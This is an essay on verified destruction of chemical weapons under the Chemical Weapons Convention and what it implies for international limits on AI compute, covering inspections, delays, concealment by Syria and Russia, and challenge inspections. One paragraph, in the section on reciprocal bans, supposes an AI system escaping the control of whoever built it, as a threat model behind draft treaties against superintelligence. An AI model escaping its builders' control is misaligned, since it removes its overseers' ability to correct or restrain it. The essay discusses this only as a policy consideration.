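# Verified destruction of chemical weapons as a precedent for restraint in AI

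## What did the Chemical Weapons Convention require, and what was destroyed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare and destroy any they hold. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague, carries out inspections to check that members comply. Eight members declared arsenals. Workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition from those arsenals on 7 July 2023, as OPCW (2023) confirmed the same day.

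People who want governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence cite this record because rival states gave up military hardware while foreign inspectors watched. Their proposals mostly concern AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the data centres that house them. The chips are usually kept together in large numbers, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) notes that they need not be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as an industrial installation of thousands of chips that needs power, cooling and networking, all of which leave traces a monitor can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which states would declare their chip clusters and keep them in monitored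 sites. Its precedents include the 97 chemical weapons factories that CWC members declared. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also takes principles from the CWC. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, but acknowledges that chip clusters have many civilian uses and sarin, a nerve agent, has none.

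### Declarations and deadlines

A state that joined the CWC had 30 days to declare what it held. Under the rules that the OPCW publishes, it had to give the total quantity of each chemical and the coordinates of every storage site, with a diagram of the site and a detailed inventory. For each type of munition, the inventory had to give the calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of agent in each one, according to *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, a copy of the same part of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The state also had to list transfers of chemical weapons to or from other countries since 1946.

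Inspectors then checked the stock against the list and attached seals that would show whether anyone had removed anything. From the day it submitted its declaration, at the latest, the state could move its weapons out of storage only to destroy them. It could maintain them, but it could not replace old agent or munition bodies.

The timetable depended on the type of weapon. Category 1 weapons contain chemicals from the treaty's Schedule 1, a list of toxic substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard agent. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and the equipment for using them. States had five years to destroy everything in Categories 2 and 3. They had to destroy 1 per cent of their Category 1 weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within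 ten, by 29 April 2007. The slow start gave states time to build and test destruction plants. Because every state had the same percentages to meet, rivals would also shrink their arsenals roughly in step, and the treaty gives "undiminished security during the destruction period" as one reason for the order of destruction.

Article IV of the treaty requires a state that possesses chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspectors.

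### What "irreversible" meant

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the word "irreversible" only in its definition of destruction. Chemicals must be converted "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making weapons, and munitions must be made unusable "in an irreversible manner". Each state could choose its own method, but could not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

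The Convention requires destruction to be "essentially irreversible". Walker (2024), who worked on the treaty at the British Foreign Office for 35 years, interprets "essentially" in chemical terms in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*. Destruction has to break the bonds that make the molecule toxic. Someone could in principle still recover the arsenic from destroyed lewisite (an arsenic-based blister agent) and make more lewisite, but starting afresh would be easier. Similarly, cutting a metal bomb casing in half is the minimum and recycling the scrap is better, but even then a foundry could recast the metal as new bombs.

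On this reading, destruction counts as irreversible when using the remains to make weapons would save no real effort compared with starting from raw materials. That is a sensible standard, but it doesn't prevent anyone from starting from raw materials. The negotiators dealt with that risk separately, through routine inspections of the civilian chemical industry and a right to demand short-notice inspections elsewhere.

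*Weapons to waste* (Clapham and Tang, 2025), a set of OPCW training slides, describes two groups of destruction methods, hot and cool. Hot methods use heat to break down the agent. For incineration, workers first separate the agent from the explosives and metal, then burn it at more than 1,000°C, pass the gases through a second furnace, and scrub and filter what is left. Alternatively, they can put the whole munition in a detonation chamber, a sealed and armoured vessel. The main cool method is neutralisation, in which the agent reacts with water or an alkali such as sodium hydroxide. The products are less toxic than the agent but still harmful, so they need a second treatment.

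### Inspection at Blue Grass

The Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky held a small part of the American stockpile, more than 100,000 shells and rockets containing mustard or nerve agent. According to the US Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*, contractors began destroying them in June 2019 and finished on 7 July 2023, eliminating 523 US tons (about 474 tonnes) of agent.

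They used both kinds of method. Mustard shells were destroyed in a detonation chamber. Nerve agent had to be removed from its munitions before it could be neutralised. The last weapons to be destroyed were M55 rockets, each with sarin, explosive and a solid-fuel motor in one tube.

Inspectors stayed on site for as long as destruction continued. According to Clapham and Tang, they confirm the identity and quantity of what the plant destroys, make sure that nobody diverts any of it, and review the plant's records, photographs and closed-circuit television footage. For rockets, for example, the declaration gives the number and the nominal fill. Inspectors count the tagged or sealed rockets out of storage and into the plant, rely on sampling and analysis to establish which agent is inside, and compare the weight of agent destroyed with the weight declared. If a rocket is missing or there is too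 little sarin, the figures don't match.

The inspectors also knew in advance what the plant was supposed to do. The treaty required the state to hand over design drawings, operating manuals, material flow rates, temperatures and pressures so that the OPCW could decide where to place its people and instruments. Changes required new paperwork, so when the operators at Blue Grass added a step to separate rockets from their motors, the United States submitted amendments to its agreement with the OPCW and to the detailed verification plan, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2023 (OPCW, 2024).

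Verification continued after material left the plant. Neutralised sarin still contains chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 2, a list of substances that have some legitimate uses but can also be ingredients for weapons. The liquid from Blue Grass therefore went to a commercial treatment site at Port Arthur, Texas, where the OPCW verified its destruction. The OPCW also verified the destruction of the rocket motors, most of which went to a detonation chamber at Anniston, Alabama. After the United States declared its last two storage sites empty, inspectors visited both and confirmed that they were.

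*Destruction*, by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), lists 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants around the world and 236,150 inspector days, the equivalent of one person working every day for about 647 years. The inspections took a little over three inspector days per tonne of agent.

### The totals

The eight possessor states declared 72,304 tonnes of Category 1 and 2 weapons (70,494 tonnes of Category 1 and 1,811 of Category 2), and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. The states also declared 417,833 Category 3 items. These figures cover only what the states declared, which may not be everything they had.

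The United States declared 27,770 tonnes of Category 1 weapons, 39 per cent of the total. The other seven states held about 42,724 tonnes, of which Russia, with the largest arsenal, had roughly 40,000. Together, Russia and the United States held well over 90 per cent of the world's declared chemical weapons.

Clapham and Tang give the year in which each state joined and the year in which it finished:

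| State | Joined the CWC | Finished destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 2003 | 2007 |
| Unnamed state | 1997 | 2008 |
| India | 1997 | 2009 |
| Syria | 2013 | 2016 |
| Russia | 1997 | 2017 |
| Libya | 2004 | 2018 |
| Iraq | 2009 | 2018 |
| United States | 1997 | 2023 |

The unnamed state, widely understood to be South Korea, asked the OPCW to keep its identity confidential. The end dates of the Libyan and Iraqi programmes are a little uncertain. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019), a background paper for a United Nations conference, puts both in late 2017.

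That paper also shows how Iraq dealt with its remaining weapons, which lay in two old bunkers. Iraq sealed the bunkers in concrete, and the OPCW verified the work and counts the Iraqi stockpile as destroyed. The tonnage above excludes these remnants. It is hard to see how entombment fits a definition of destruction that requires chemical conversion, or a rule against burial. The amounts are too small to change the overall result, but the "100 per cent" figure includes a case in which the parties settled for making the weapons inaccessible.

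### The delays

No possessor had finished by the deadline of 29 April 2007. Albania, which had a tiny stock, finished that July. The treaty let members extend the deadline for a state that showed good reasons, but not beyond 29 April 2012, 15 years after the treaty took effect. Russia and the United States both received extensions to that date and missed it, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. Since the treaty allowed no further extension, the other members settled for new target dates and regular progress reports. The last American target was 30 September 2023, and the United States finished twelve weeks early.

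The American delay is better explained by local opposition to incineration than by bad faith. Congress had ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1986, well before there was a treaty, and the Army began the work in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. By 2012 it had finished there and at six sites on the mainland, leaving only Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky. Residents near several depots had fought the Army's plans for incinerators since the 1980s, chiefly because they feared what might escape from the stacks. Congress responded by requiring the Defense Department to assess and demonstrate alternatives to burning, and the plants at the two remaining depots were built to use them. Pueblo began destroying weapons in March 2015 and Blue Grass in June 2019, so the main work at both started after the treaty's final deadline had passed. In September 2019 the United States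 still had about 7 per cent of its Category 1 stockpile left.

Neutralisation itself can be quick. In 2014 the United States fitted a ship, the *Cape Ray*, with portable equipment to neutralise chemicals removed from Syria. Clapham and Tang put the system's capacity at 5 to 25 tonnes a day and the amount destroyed on board at about 690 tonnes, more than Blue Grass destroyed in four years. But the Syrian chemicals were bulk liquids, while the agent at Blue Grass was inside ageing munitions, next to explosives and propellant. The plant also had to satisfy American environmental law and its neighbours.

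Destroying chemical agents worldwide also proved much harder and costlier than expected, according to NACWC, because of the need to protect people and the environment. The American programme alone cost tens of billions of dollars, many times the mid-1980s estimates.

Although destruction ran late, the weapons stayed under inspection throughout and the verified total kept rising, so other states could tell a slow programme from a dishonest one. Still, for more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline, one of its most powerful members had weapons it was legally required to destroy, and the other members did not use the sanctions the treaty provides, such as suspending a member's rights.

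### Factories: demolition or conversion

The treaty also required members to close every chemical weapons factory within 90 days of joining. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, Part V of the treaty's Verification Annex, describes closure as disconnecting the production equipment, blocking the pipes with blind flanges, and cutting the road and rail links that heavy transport would need. Inspectors arrived within the following month to confirm that production had stopped, check the inventory and attach seals. After that, they could return up to four times a year at 48 hours' notice, with access to every part of the site.

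By default, the convention required states to demolish their chemical weapons factories, including both ordinary and specialised buildings and equipment. States had ten years to destroy factories for Schedule 1 chemicals and five years to destroy the others. A state could temporarily convert a factory into a plant for destroying weapons, but it then had to demolish that plant too.

A state that wanted to keep a factory for peaceful work had to ask. Its request had to justify the conversion, name the chemicals it would make or use there, and explain how it would prevent any standby capacity to produce weapons. Inspectors visited, the Director-General made recommendations, and the decision lay with the full conference of member states, on the Executive Council's advice. Approval came with these conditions:

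- The state had to destroy all specialised equipment.
- It had to remove every special feature that distinguished the buildings from ordinary chemical works.
- The converted plant could never handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals.
- It could not make other highly toxic chemicals unless the Executive Council found that they posed no risk to the treaty.

The original deadline for conversion was six years after the treaty took effect. For ten years after the Director-General certified a conversion, inspectors could enter the facility at any time, look at anything and take samples from any area, and the state had to report each year on what it was doing there.

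The treaty left the Executive Council to decide what would happen after those ten years. Walker recounts that Russia objected to any further checks, while other members wanted some to continue. They compromised in 2012 on at least one more inspection of each plant, followed by five years of monitoring. So some governments still worried about plants that had lost all their specialised equipment a decade earlier, presumably because it is easier to start making weapons in a building with pipes, power and trained chemists than on an empty site.

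Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons factories. The OPCW confirms that its Director-General has certified all of them, 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted. All 14 states destroyed factories, but according to the OPCW's 2019 paper, only five converted any. Seven of the converted factories were still being monitored in 2024, according to NACWC.

One of the 23 was the Libyan plant at Rabta, which Libya had built in the 1980s to make chemical agents and had passed off as a pharmaceutical factory. When Libya joined in 2004, it asked to convert the plant into a real pharmaceutical factory. The six-year deadline had expired the year before, so the rules would have required Libya to demolish the plant. The members instead added a paragraph to the Verification Annex that gives late joiners up to six years from their own date of entry, with every other condition unchanged. Inspectors have a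 right of access to converted plants, but in 2023 the OPCW had to abandon all four inspections it had planned in Libya and Iraq because of the security situation there.

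## Did states give up weapons that they still valued?

The strength of chemical disarmament as a precedent depends on how much states still valued the weapons they destroyed. If gas was still useful in the 1990s, rival powers gave up a real military advantage and relied on inspectors to make sure everyone else did the same. If it was no longer useful, they were mostly disposing of old stock, and the case has less bearing on AI.

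### The case that gas was useful

The United States and the Soviet Union kept large stocks of chemical agents for decades, at considerable cost and some danger to people nearby. Soviet commanders seem to have had plans to use them. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), a paper from a conservative American think tank, credits the Soviet army with about 85,000 specialist chemical troops and a doctrine of massive surprise chemical attacks, from the front line back to airfields and supply depots. Agents that linger on the ground would protect the flanks of an advance, and gas would spare the bridges, airfields and factories that an invader wanted intact.

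The paper argues for rearmament and relies on Western analysts, not Soviet documents. The estimates it cites for the share of Soviet munitions that contained chemicals range from 5 to 30 per cent, so nobody outside the Soviet Union knew much about the true share.

The Reagan administration wanted to respond with binary weapons. A binary shell is safer to store and ship because it keeps two less toxic chemicals apart until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The military argument for these weapons was that troops who expect gas have to fight in masks, gloves and heavy overgarments, which slow them down. If NATO could reply with gas, Soviet troops would have to wear protective suits too, and the attacker would lose the advantage. The Heritage Foundation paper dismisses the alternative, a threat to answer gas with nuclear weapons, as not credible. Congress refused to fund production in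 1982, but the Army was making binary artillery shells by the end of the decade.

The best evidence that gas was useful is Iraq's use of it against Iran in the 1980s, at first to stop mass infantry assaults and later to clear the way for its own attacks. A government fighting for its survival kept using gas for several years, which is hard to explain if gas is useless to everyone.

### The case that it was not

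A mask and protective clothing give a soldier nearly complete protection against every known chemical agent, and nothing comparable exists against explosives. *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (Meselson, 1990) bases its argument on this difference. Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had campaigned against chemical weapons for years, concedes that against troops without masks, gas could match or beat the same weight of high explosive, and could do much better if the troops were in foxholes.

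An attacker needed about a ton of sarin, or some 300 heavy artillery shells, to cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across one square kilometre of open ground. Wind, temperature and terrain could change that amount by a factor of ten or more, so a commander could not be sure what a given barrage would do. Against an enemy with masks, it would do little. According to Meselson, in every war since 1918 in which one side used gas, the other side had no masks at first.

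The First World War fits this account. Gas caused about 3 per cent of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front. Germany alone had mustard agent for more than a year, with no visible effect on the course of the fighting.

US Army studies in the 1960s concluded that conventional weapons cause more casualties than gas among protected troops. After that, the main argument for gas was that it would burden enemy troops by making them wear protective suits. Meselson accepts that this burden is real in hot weather, when a full suit has about the same effect as raising the temperature by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. But field exercises in cool or temperate weather showed that trained units could still carry out their missions in suits. The Bigeye, a binary bomb, was meant to spray nerve agent on damaged runways so that repair crews would have to work in suits. Meselson argues that the attacker would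 risk aircraft and crews over heavily defended bases, while the defender could send more repair workers. The field exercises are better evidence than either side's projections, and they weaken the main argument for binary weapons in Europe.

Meselson thinks gas had only a minor effect on the Iran–Iraq war too. Iran attributed few of its battle casualties to gas, and it was desperately short of tanks, artillery, aircraft and spare parts. He wrote less than two years after the war, using the casualty figures Iran had released by then, so he may have underestimated the effect.

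The historian Bret Devereaux explains the Iraqi case differently in acoup.blog's *Collections* (2020), an essay on why modern armies stopped using gas. He separates armies that rely on concealment and rapid movement from armies that dig in. Gas suits the first kind badly, because contaminated ground blocks the attacker's own advance, and because an opponent of the same kind can give each soldier a mask and suit for less than the price of a rifle. Poorer armies often lack both masks and accurate conventional weapons. On this view, Iraq turned to gas because it couldn't fight a modern war of movement. Devereaux judges gas by whether it does a job better than the next best weapon, and concludes that for a well-equipped army it doesn't.

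Devereaux's most persuasive evidence is a comparison with other treaties. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined the CWC, but have stayed out of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions despite strong humanitarian arguments for them. The obvious difference is that their armed forces expected to need mines and cluster munitions, but not chemical weapons. Devereaux concludes that states ban weapons only "after they are basically useless anyway".

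Low military value made gas easier to give up, but that can't be the whole explanation. By his own account, gas was a poor weapon for strong armies from 1918 onwards, yet the great powers went on making it for decades. Erath (2023), in *Good News on Chemical Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that the United States had no plan to use its stockpile and kept it because potential adversaries had stockpiles of their own.

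### What the United States gave up, 1985 to 1997

The United States first decided to destroy its old chemical weapons as part of a plan to replace them. In November 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of the existing stockpile "in conjunction with the acquisition of binary chemical weapons", according to the original text preserved in the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (1994). If the new weapons were late, the Pentagon could keep up to 10 per cent of the old ones past the deadline.

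Much of that stockpile was already obsolete, a point made most loudly by people who wanted more chemical weapons. According to the Heritage Foundation, 61 per cent of the agent was in bulk containers and the United States had no working plant to load it into munitions. Many of the finished rounds fitted guns and rocket launchers that the services were retiring. Advocates of new weapons had an interest in disparaging the old ones, however. The 10 per cent reserve suggests that Congress still thought some of them worth keeping as insurance, and nobody in 1985 was proposing that the United States give up chemical weapons altogether.

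On 1 June 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons, as History's *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production* (2010) recounts. This time the United States was giving up a new weapon, the binary shell, which was in production. The Bigeye bomb was having problems, however, and Meselson had written a few weeks earlier that it would probably never be produced. The agreement also provided for inspections and would have cut each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes, but it never came into force. Neither government was yet ready to give up all its chemical weapons. It is harder to tell how much the Soviet side thought it was losing. Devereaux believes that Soviet planners had been losing interest in gas through the 1980s, but he is tentative and doesn't read Russian.

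The bigger change came on 13 May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, when President George H.W. Bush renounced the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, and promised to destroy the whole stockpile within ten years (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). Retaliation had been the stockpile's official purpose, so there was now little reason to keep any of it. The war had also shown how little an advanced army needed gas. The American-led coalition had defeated a chemically armed opponent with conventional forces alone, losing 292 killed in action against more than 25,000 Iraqis, by Devereaux's figures.

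Bush's decision was only partly unilateral, although the Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, written that summer, describes it as unilateral. Both promises were to take effect with the CWC, but the treaty needed only 65 ratifications to come into force, and Moscow's did not have to be one of them.

When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it had to make few new concessions on existing weapons. In 1992 Congress had stopped tying destruction of the old stockpile to binary weapons and had set a deadline of the end of 2004 for destroying it. The same law provided that a treaty's deadline would replace the domestic one, so ratification gave the Army more time, until 2007. The United States did give up the option of building new chemical weapons, and it agreed to let foreign inspectors in.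 It also ratified before Russia, its main rival, which did so in November. That order makes most sense if American leaders no longer thought they needed chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack.

The governments that had found gas most useful did not give it up voluntarily. Iraq had to surrender most of its chemical weapons to United Nations inspectors after its defeat in 1991, and Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

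### The substitute argument

If the great powers gave up chemical weapons because they had better weapons, the precedent may not extend to a technology with no replacement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) raise this objection more generally in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, finding no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. They add that smaller states have accepted such limits, but often in return for a major power's protection.

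They support the claim with three treaties:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that added little to a nuclear arsenal. British analysts at the time saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower thought militarily useful.
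- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that did not work well. The United States withdrew when they began to look viable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues list the CWC as a precedent for international verification and note its "intrusive verification regime", yet they also write that their list of arms control treaties contains no precedent for verified limits that would constrain the major powers. The CWC did constrain the United States and Russia, which both destroyed their declared arsenals in front of inspectors. Their claim that there is no precedent holds for gas only because gas had substitutes. This is well supported for the United States, since high explosive was better at causing casualties and nuclear weapons were better at deterring attack, but the evidence for the Soviet Union is thinner.

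The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also appears in their list without discussion, is a harder case for them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleships, scrap many of those they had or were building, and largely stop laying down new ones for ten years. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and no other ship could reliably replace them in a battle between fleets. Every signatory still kept a battle fleet, several put money into cruisers instead, and Japan left at the end of 1936. Even so, for more than a decade rival powers restricted a weapon they valued highly, which counts against the strongest form of the claim.

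The claim is also hard to refute, because almost every weapon has some substitute. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, with inspectors watching. A defender of the claim can answer that missiles on submarines and aircraft could reach the same targets.

If this argument is right, a verified ban on AI gets harder as the technology becomes more distinctive. If advanced AI gave a military something that nothing else could, the destruction of chemical weapons would not show that a great power would give it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a club modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is more feasible, because the leading powers would keep the technology and only stop it from spreading. They acknowledge that this would do little about the dangers of a race between the club's members.

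### Would a reciprocal ban remove the reason to keep a weapon?

The naval treaty suggests a reply to the substitute argument. Battleships were mainly for fighting other battleships, so if every navy had fewer of them, each could stay about as safe as before. Part of a weapon's value therefore depends on what rivals hold. The same reasoning applies to Erath's account of the American stockpile. If the United States kept gas because its adversaries had it, a treaty that removed theirs would also remove its reason to keep any.

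Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether one is feasible. Whether they want one depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. For a limit to be feasible, states need a clear rule they can keep, a way to check on one another, and preferably only a few countries whose agreement is essential. Even when these conditions hold, they argue, compliance depends mainly on reciprocity, because states fear that rivals will respond in kind if they break the rule.

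Chemical weapons meet these conditions unusually well. The CWC is a complete ban with inspectors, and nearly all the declared weapons belonged to two countries. But Lamberth and Scharre consider military value the decisive condition. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but they are also so much more useful that no nuclear power has come close to giving them up under a general ban. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are "not especially valuable".

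The low value of chemical weapons made it easier for states to rely on reciprocity. If one state secretly kept some gas after every other state had destroyed its own, it would gain little against a modern army, because the CWC allows members to keep masks and suits. States could therefore accept some risk of being deceived. The United States has gone further and given up its chemical weapons even though North Korea is thought to have them. Erath takes this as evidence that a country can be secure without matching every rival. It also suggests that by the end the United States did not need full reciprocity, since its other weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack.

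Advanced AI is different because much of its value does not depend on rivals having it. A system that speeds up weapons design or finds weaknesses in computer networks is useful to a state whether or not its rivals have one, and probably more useful if they don't. A reciprocal ban would remove the fear of falling behind but increase the reward for secretly being the only state with such a system. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that reciprocity works only if the injured side can retaliate later, and with advanced AI a single violation might give the violator enough power to prevent retaliation. No cheap defence comparable to a gas mask is in sight. So the reply works for gas, and to a fair extent for battleships, but not for a technology that is valuable to a sole owner.

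One important exception would arise if leaders came to believe that a certain kind of AI system would escape the control of whoever built it. A state would then gain no advantage from being the only builder, and would have less reason to cheat than it had with gas. Draft treaties against superintelligence depend on something like this belief. The leading powers would have to share it widely, and it would apply only to the dangerous systems, so chips would remain as valuable as before for everything else. Lamberth and Scharre point out that many militaries already regard AI as "game-changing", which makes restraint harder. They also find that states can more easily ban a weapon before their forces depend on it, as they did with lasers designed to blind, so a limit on AI is likely to be easier to agree before armed forces have built the systems into their plans.

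## Does verified destruction show that a state has disarmed?

A state has disarmed if it declared all its chemical weapons and destroyed them. Inspectors at a destruction plant can confirm the destruction by counting munitions and weighing agent. They can't confirm that the state declared everything, because an undeclared shell never reaches the plant. Arms control specialists call a declaration correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of "declared" stockpiles, but made no finding that the declarations were complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI compute in the same way, into verifying declared uses and showing that there are no undeclared ones.

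Checking that a declaration is complete is much harder, because inspectors would have to show that nothing undeclared remains anywhere in the country. They can compare the declaration with production records, chemical purchases, samples from old plants and interviews with former staff. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Syria under Assad

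Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, eventually, 27 factories. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals and factories.

Inspectors have never been able to confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its 152nd monthly report, counts 26 problems that staff had raised with the declaration since 2014, of which only seven had been resolved. The other 19 involve "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify. In one case, Syria had declared that a factory was never used, but inspectors concluded that nerve agent had been produced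 or loaded into weapons there.

Meanwhile, government forces continued their attacks, using sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and chlorine on Douma a year later, and the United States responded to both with air strikes (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The chlorine attacks broke the treaty but don't show that the declaration was incomplete, because chlorine is an industrial chemical that states may keep for civilian use. The sarin attacks do show this, because a government that had given up its whole stock would have had no sarin to use.

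At first the OPCW could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. A joint panel with the United Nations could name perpetrators, and it blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, but Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in late 2017. In June 2018, CWC members voted to give the OPCW its own investigation team. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah on three days in March 2017.

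The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in those attacks and any others it still had, and to resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Assad's government denied throughout that it had used chemical weapons, and Russia rejected the investigators' findings. In June 2026, China's envoy complained that some OPCW accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

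### What inspectors found after December 2024

The new Syrian authorities, who took power when Assad fell in December 2024, let inspectors go almost anywhere that was safe. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information pointing to more than 100 others. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from barrels buried in soil contained chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

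The main discovery came in May 2026, when a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents, at sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Some of the bombs match the type that fell on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets match those fired at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. These matches fit the investigators' conclusions and are hard to reconcile with Assad's denials, though they don't prove who used the weapons.

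Syria then declared another factory, two storage sites and a nerve agent ingredient new to the inspectors (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Its inspectors identified suspected production or weapons equipment in early November, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). The same news agency reports that on 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

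Nobody yet knows how much Assad held back. The OPCW (2026) has begun a full inventory of the programme, but Syria's envoy in The Hague told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". After Assad fell, Israel bombed what it described as leftover chemical weapons capabilities, and the strikes may have destroyed evidence along with weapons.

In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, by consensus according to Eyon (2026) in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Council cited a "significant change in circumstances". The original decision required Syria to first complete all the measures that Assad had ignored, and in May it had completed none of them. Members had loosened that condition in November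 2025 so that the Council could take account of progress. They rewarded cooperation rather than a complete declaration, which seems fair to a government that is itself still looking for the weapons.

Libya had also hidden chemical weapons, on a smaller scale. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred mustard shells that he had left out of the 2004 declaration. In both Libya and Syria, the hidden munitions came to light only after the government changed. OPCW staff had known for a decade that Syria's figures were wrong, but they didn't know which buildings to search.

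### Russia after 2017

Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. In March 2018, someone in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

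British scientists identified the nerve agent as a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed this, but the OPCW did not say where the agent came from. The British government blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies any involvement and denies ever having had a Novichok programme.

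The pattern repeated in August 2020, when the opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent, and OPCW laboratories confirmed a nerve agent of that type. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which denied it and said its own doctors had found no poison.

Poisoning one person takes a tiny quantity of nerve agent, so these attacks are no evidence that Russia kept an arsenal. If the British and German accounts are right, Russia kept a small capability that it had never declared, and inspectors could not have discovered it by watching Russia destroy its declared weapons.

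The CWC lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In May 2024, the US State Department determined that Russian forces had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW considered the evidence it had at the time "insufficiently substantiated", as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Ukraine then asked for help from the OPCW, which confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the front line in three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. The reports did not identify who had used it or confirm chloropicrin. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russian use of both chemicals was widespread and increasing. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

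### The inspection that nobody has requested

The negotiators of the CWC expected that some members would hide things. Their answer was the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at the request of one member that suspects another. It works as follows:

1. The accuser sends a request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, naming the site and the suspected breach, with the evidence for it.
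2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty, but only by a three-quarters majority. The accused state cannot refuse, and gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
3. The accused state must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. Inspectors can then watch the exits and check departing vehicles.
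4. The two sides negotiate access, which must begin within 108 hours of arrival. The state may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means.
5. The team has up to 84 hours inside, unless the state agrees to more, and delivers its final report within 30 days. The Council decides whether there was a breach, and also whether the accuser abused its right.

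An accused state could therefore have about five days between the first warning and the moment an inspector enters a building. That is plenty of time to remove a flask of nerve agent, but probably not every trace of a factory.

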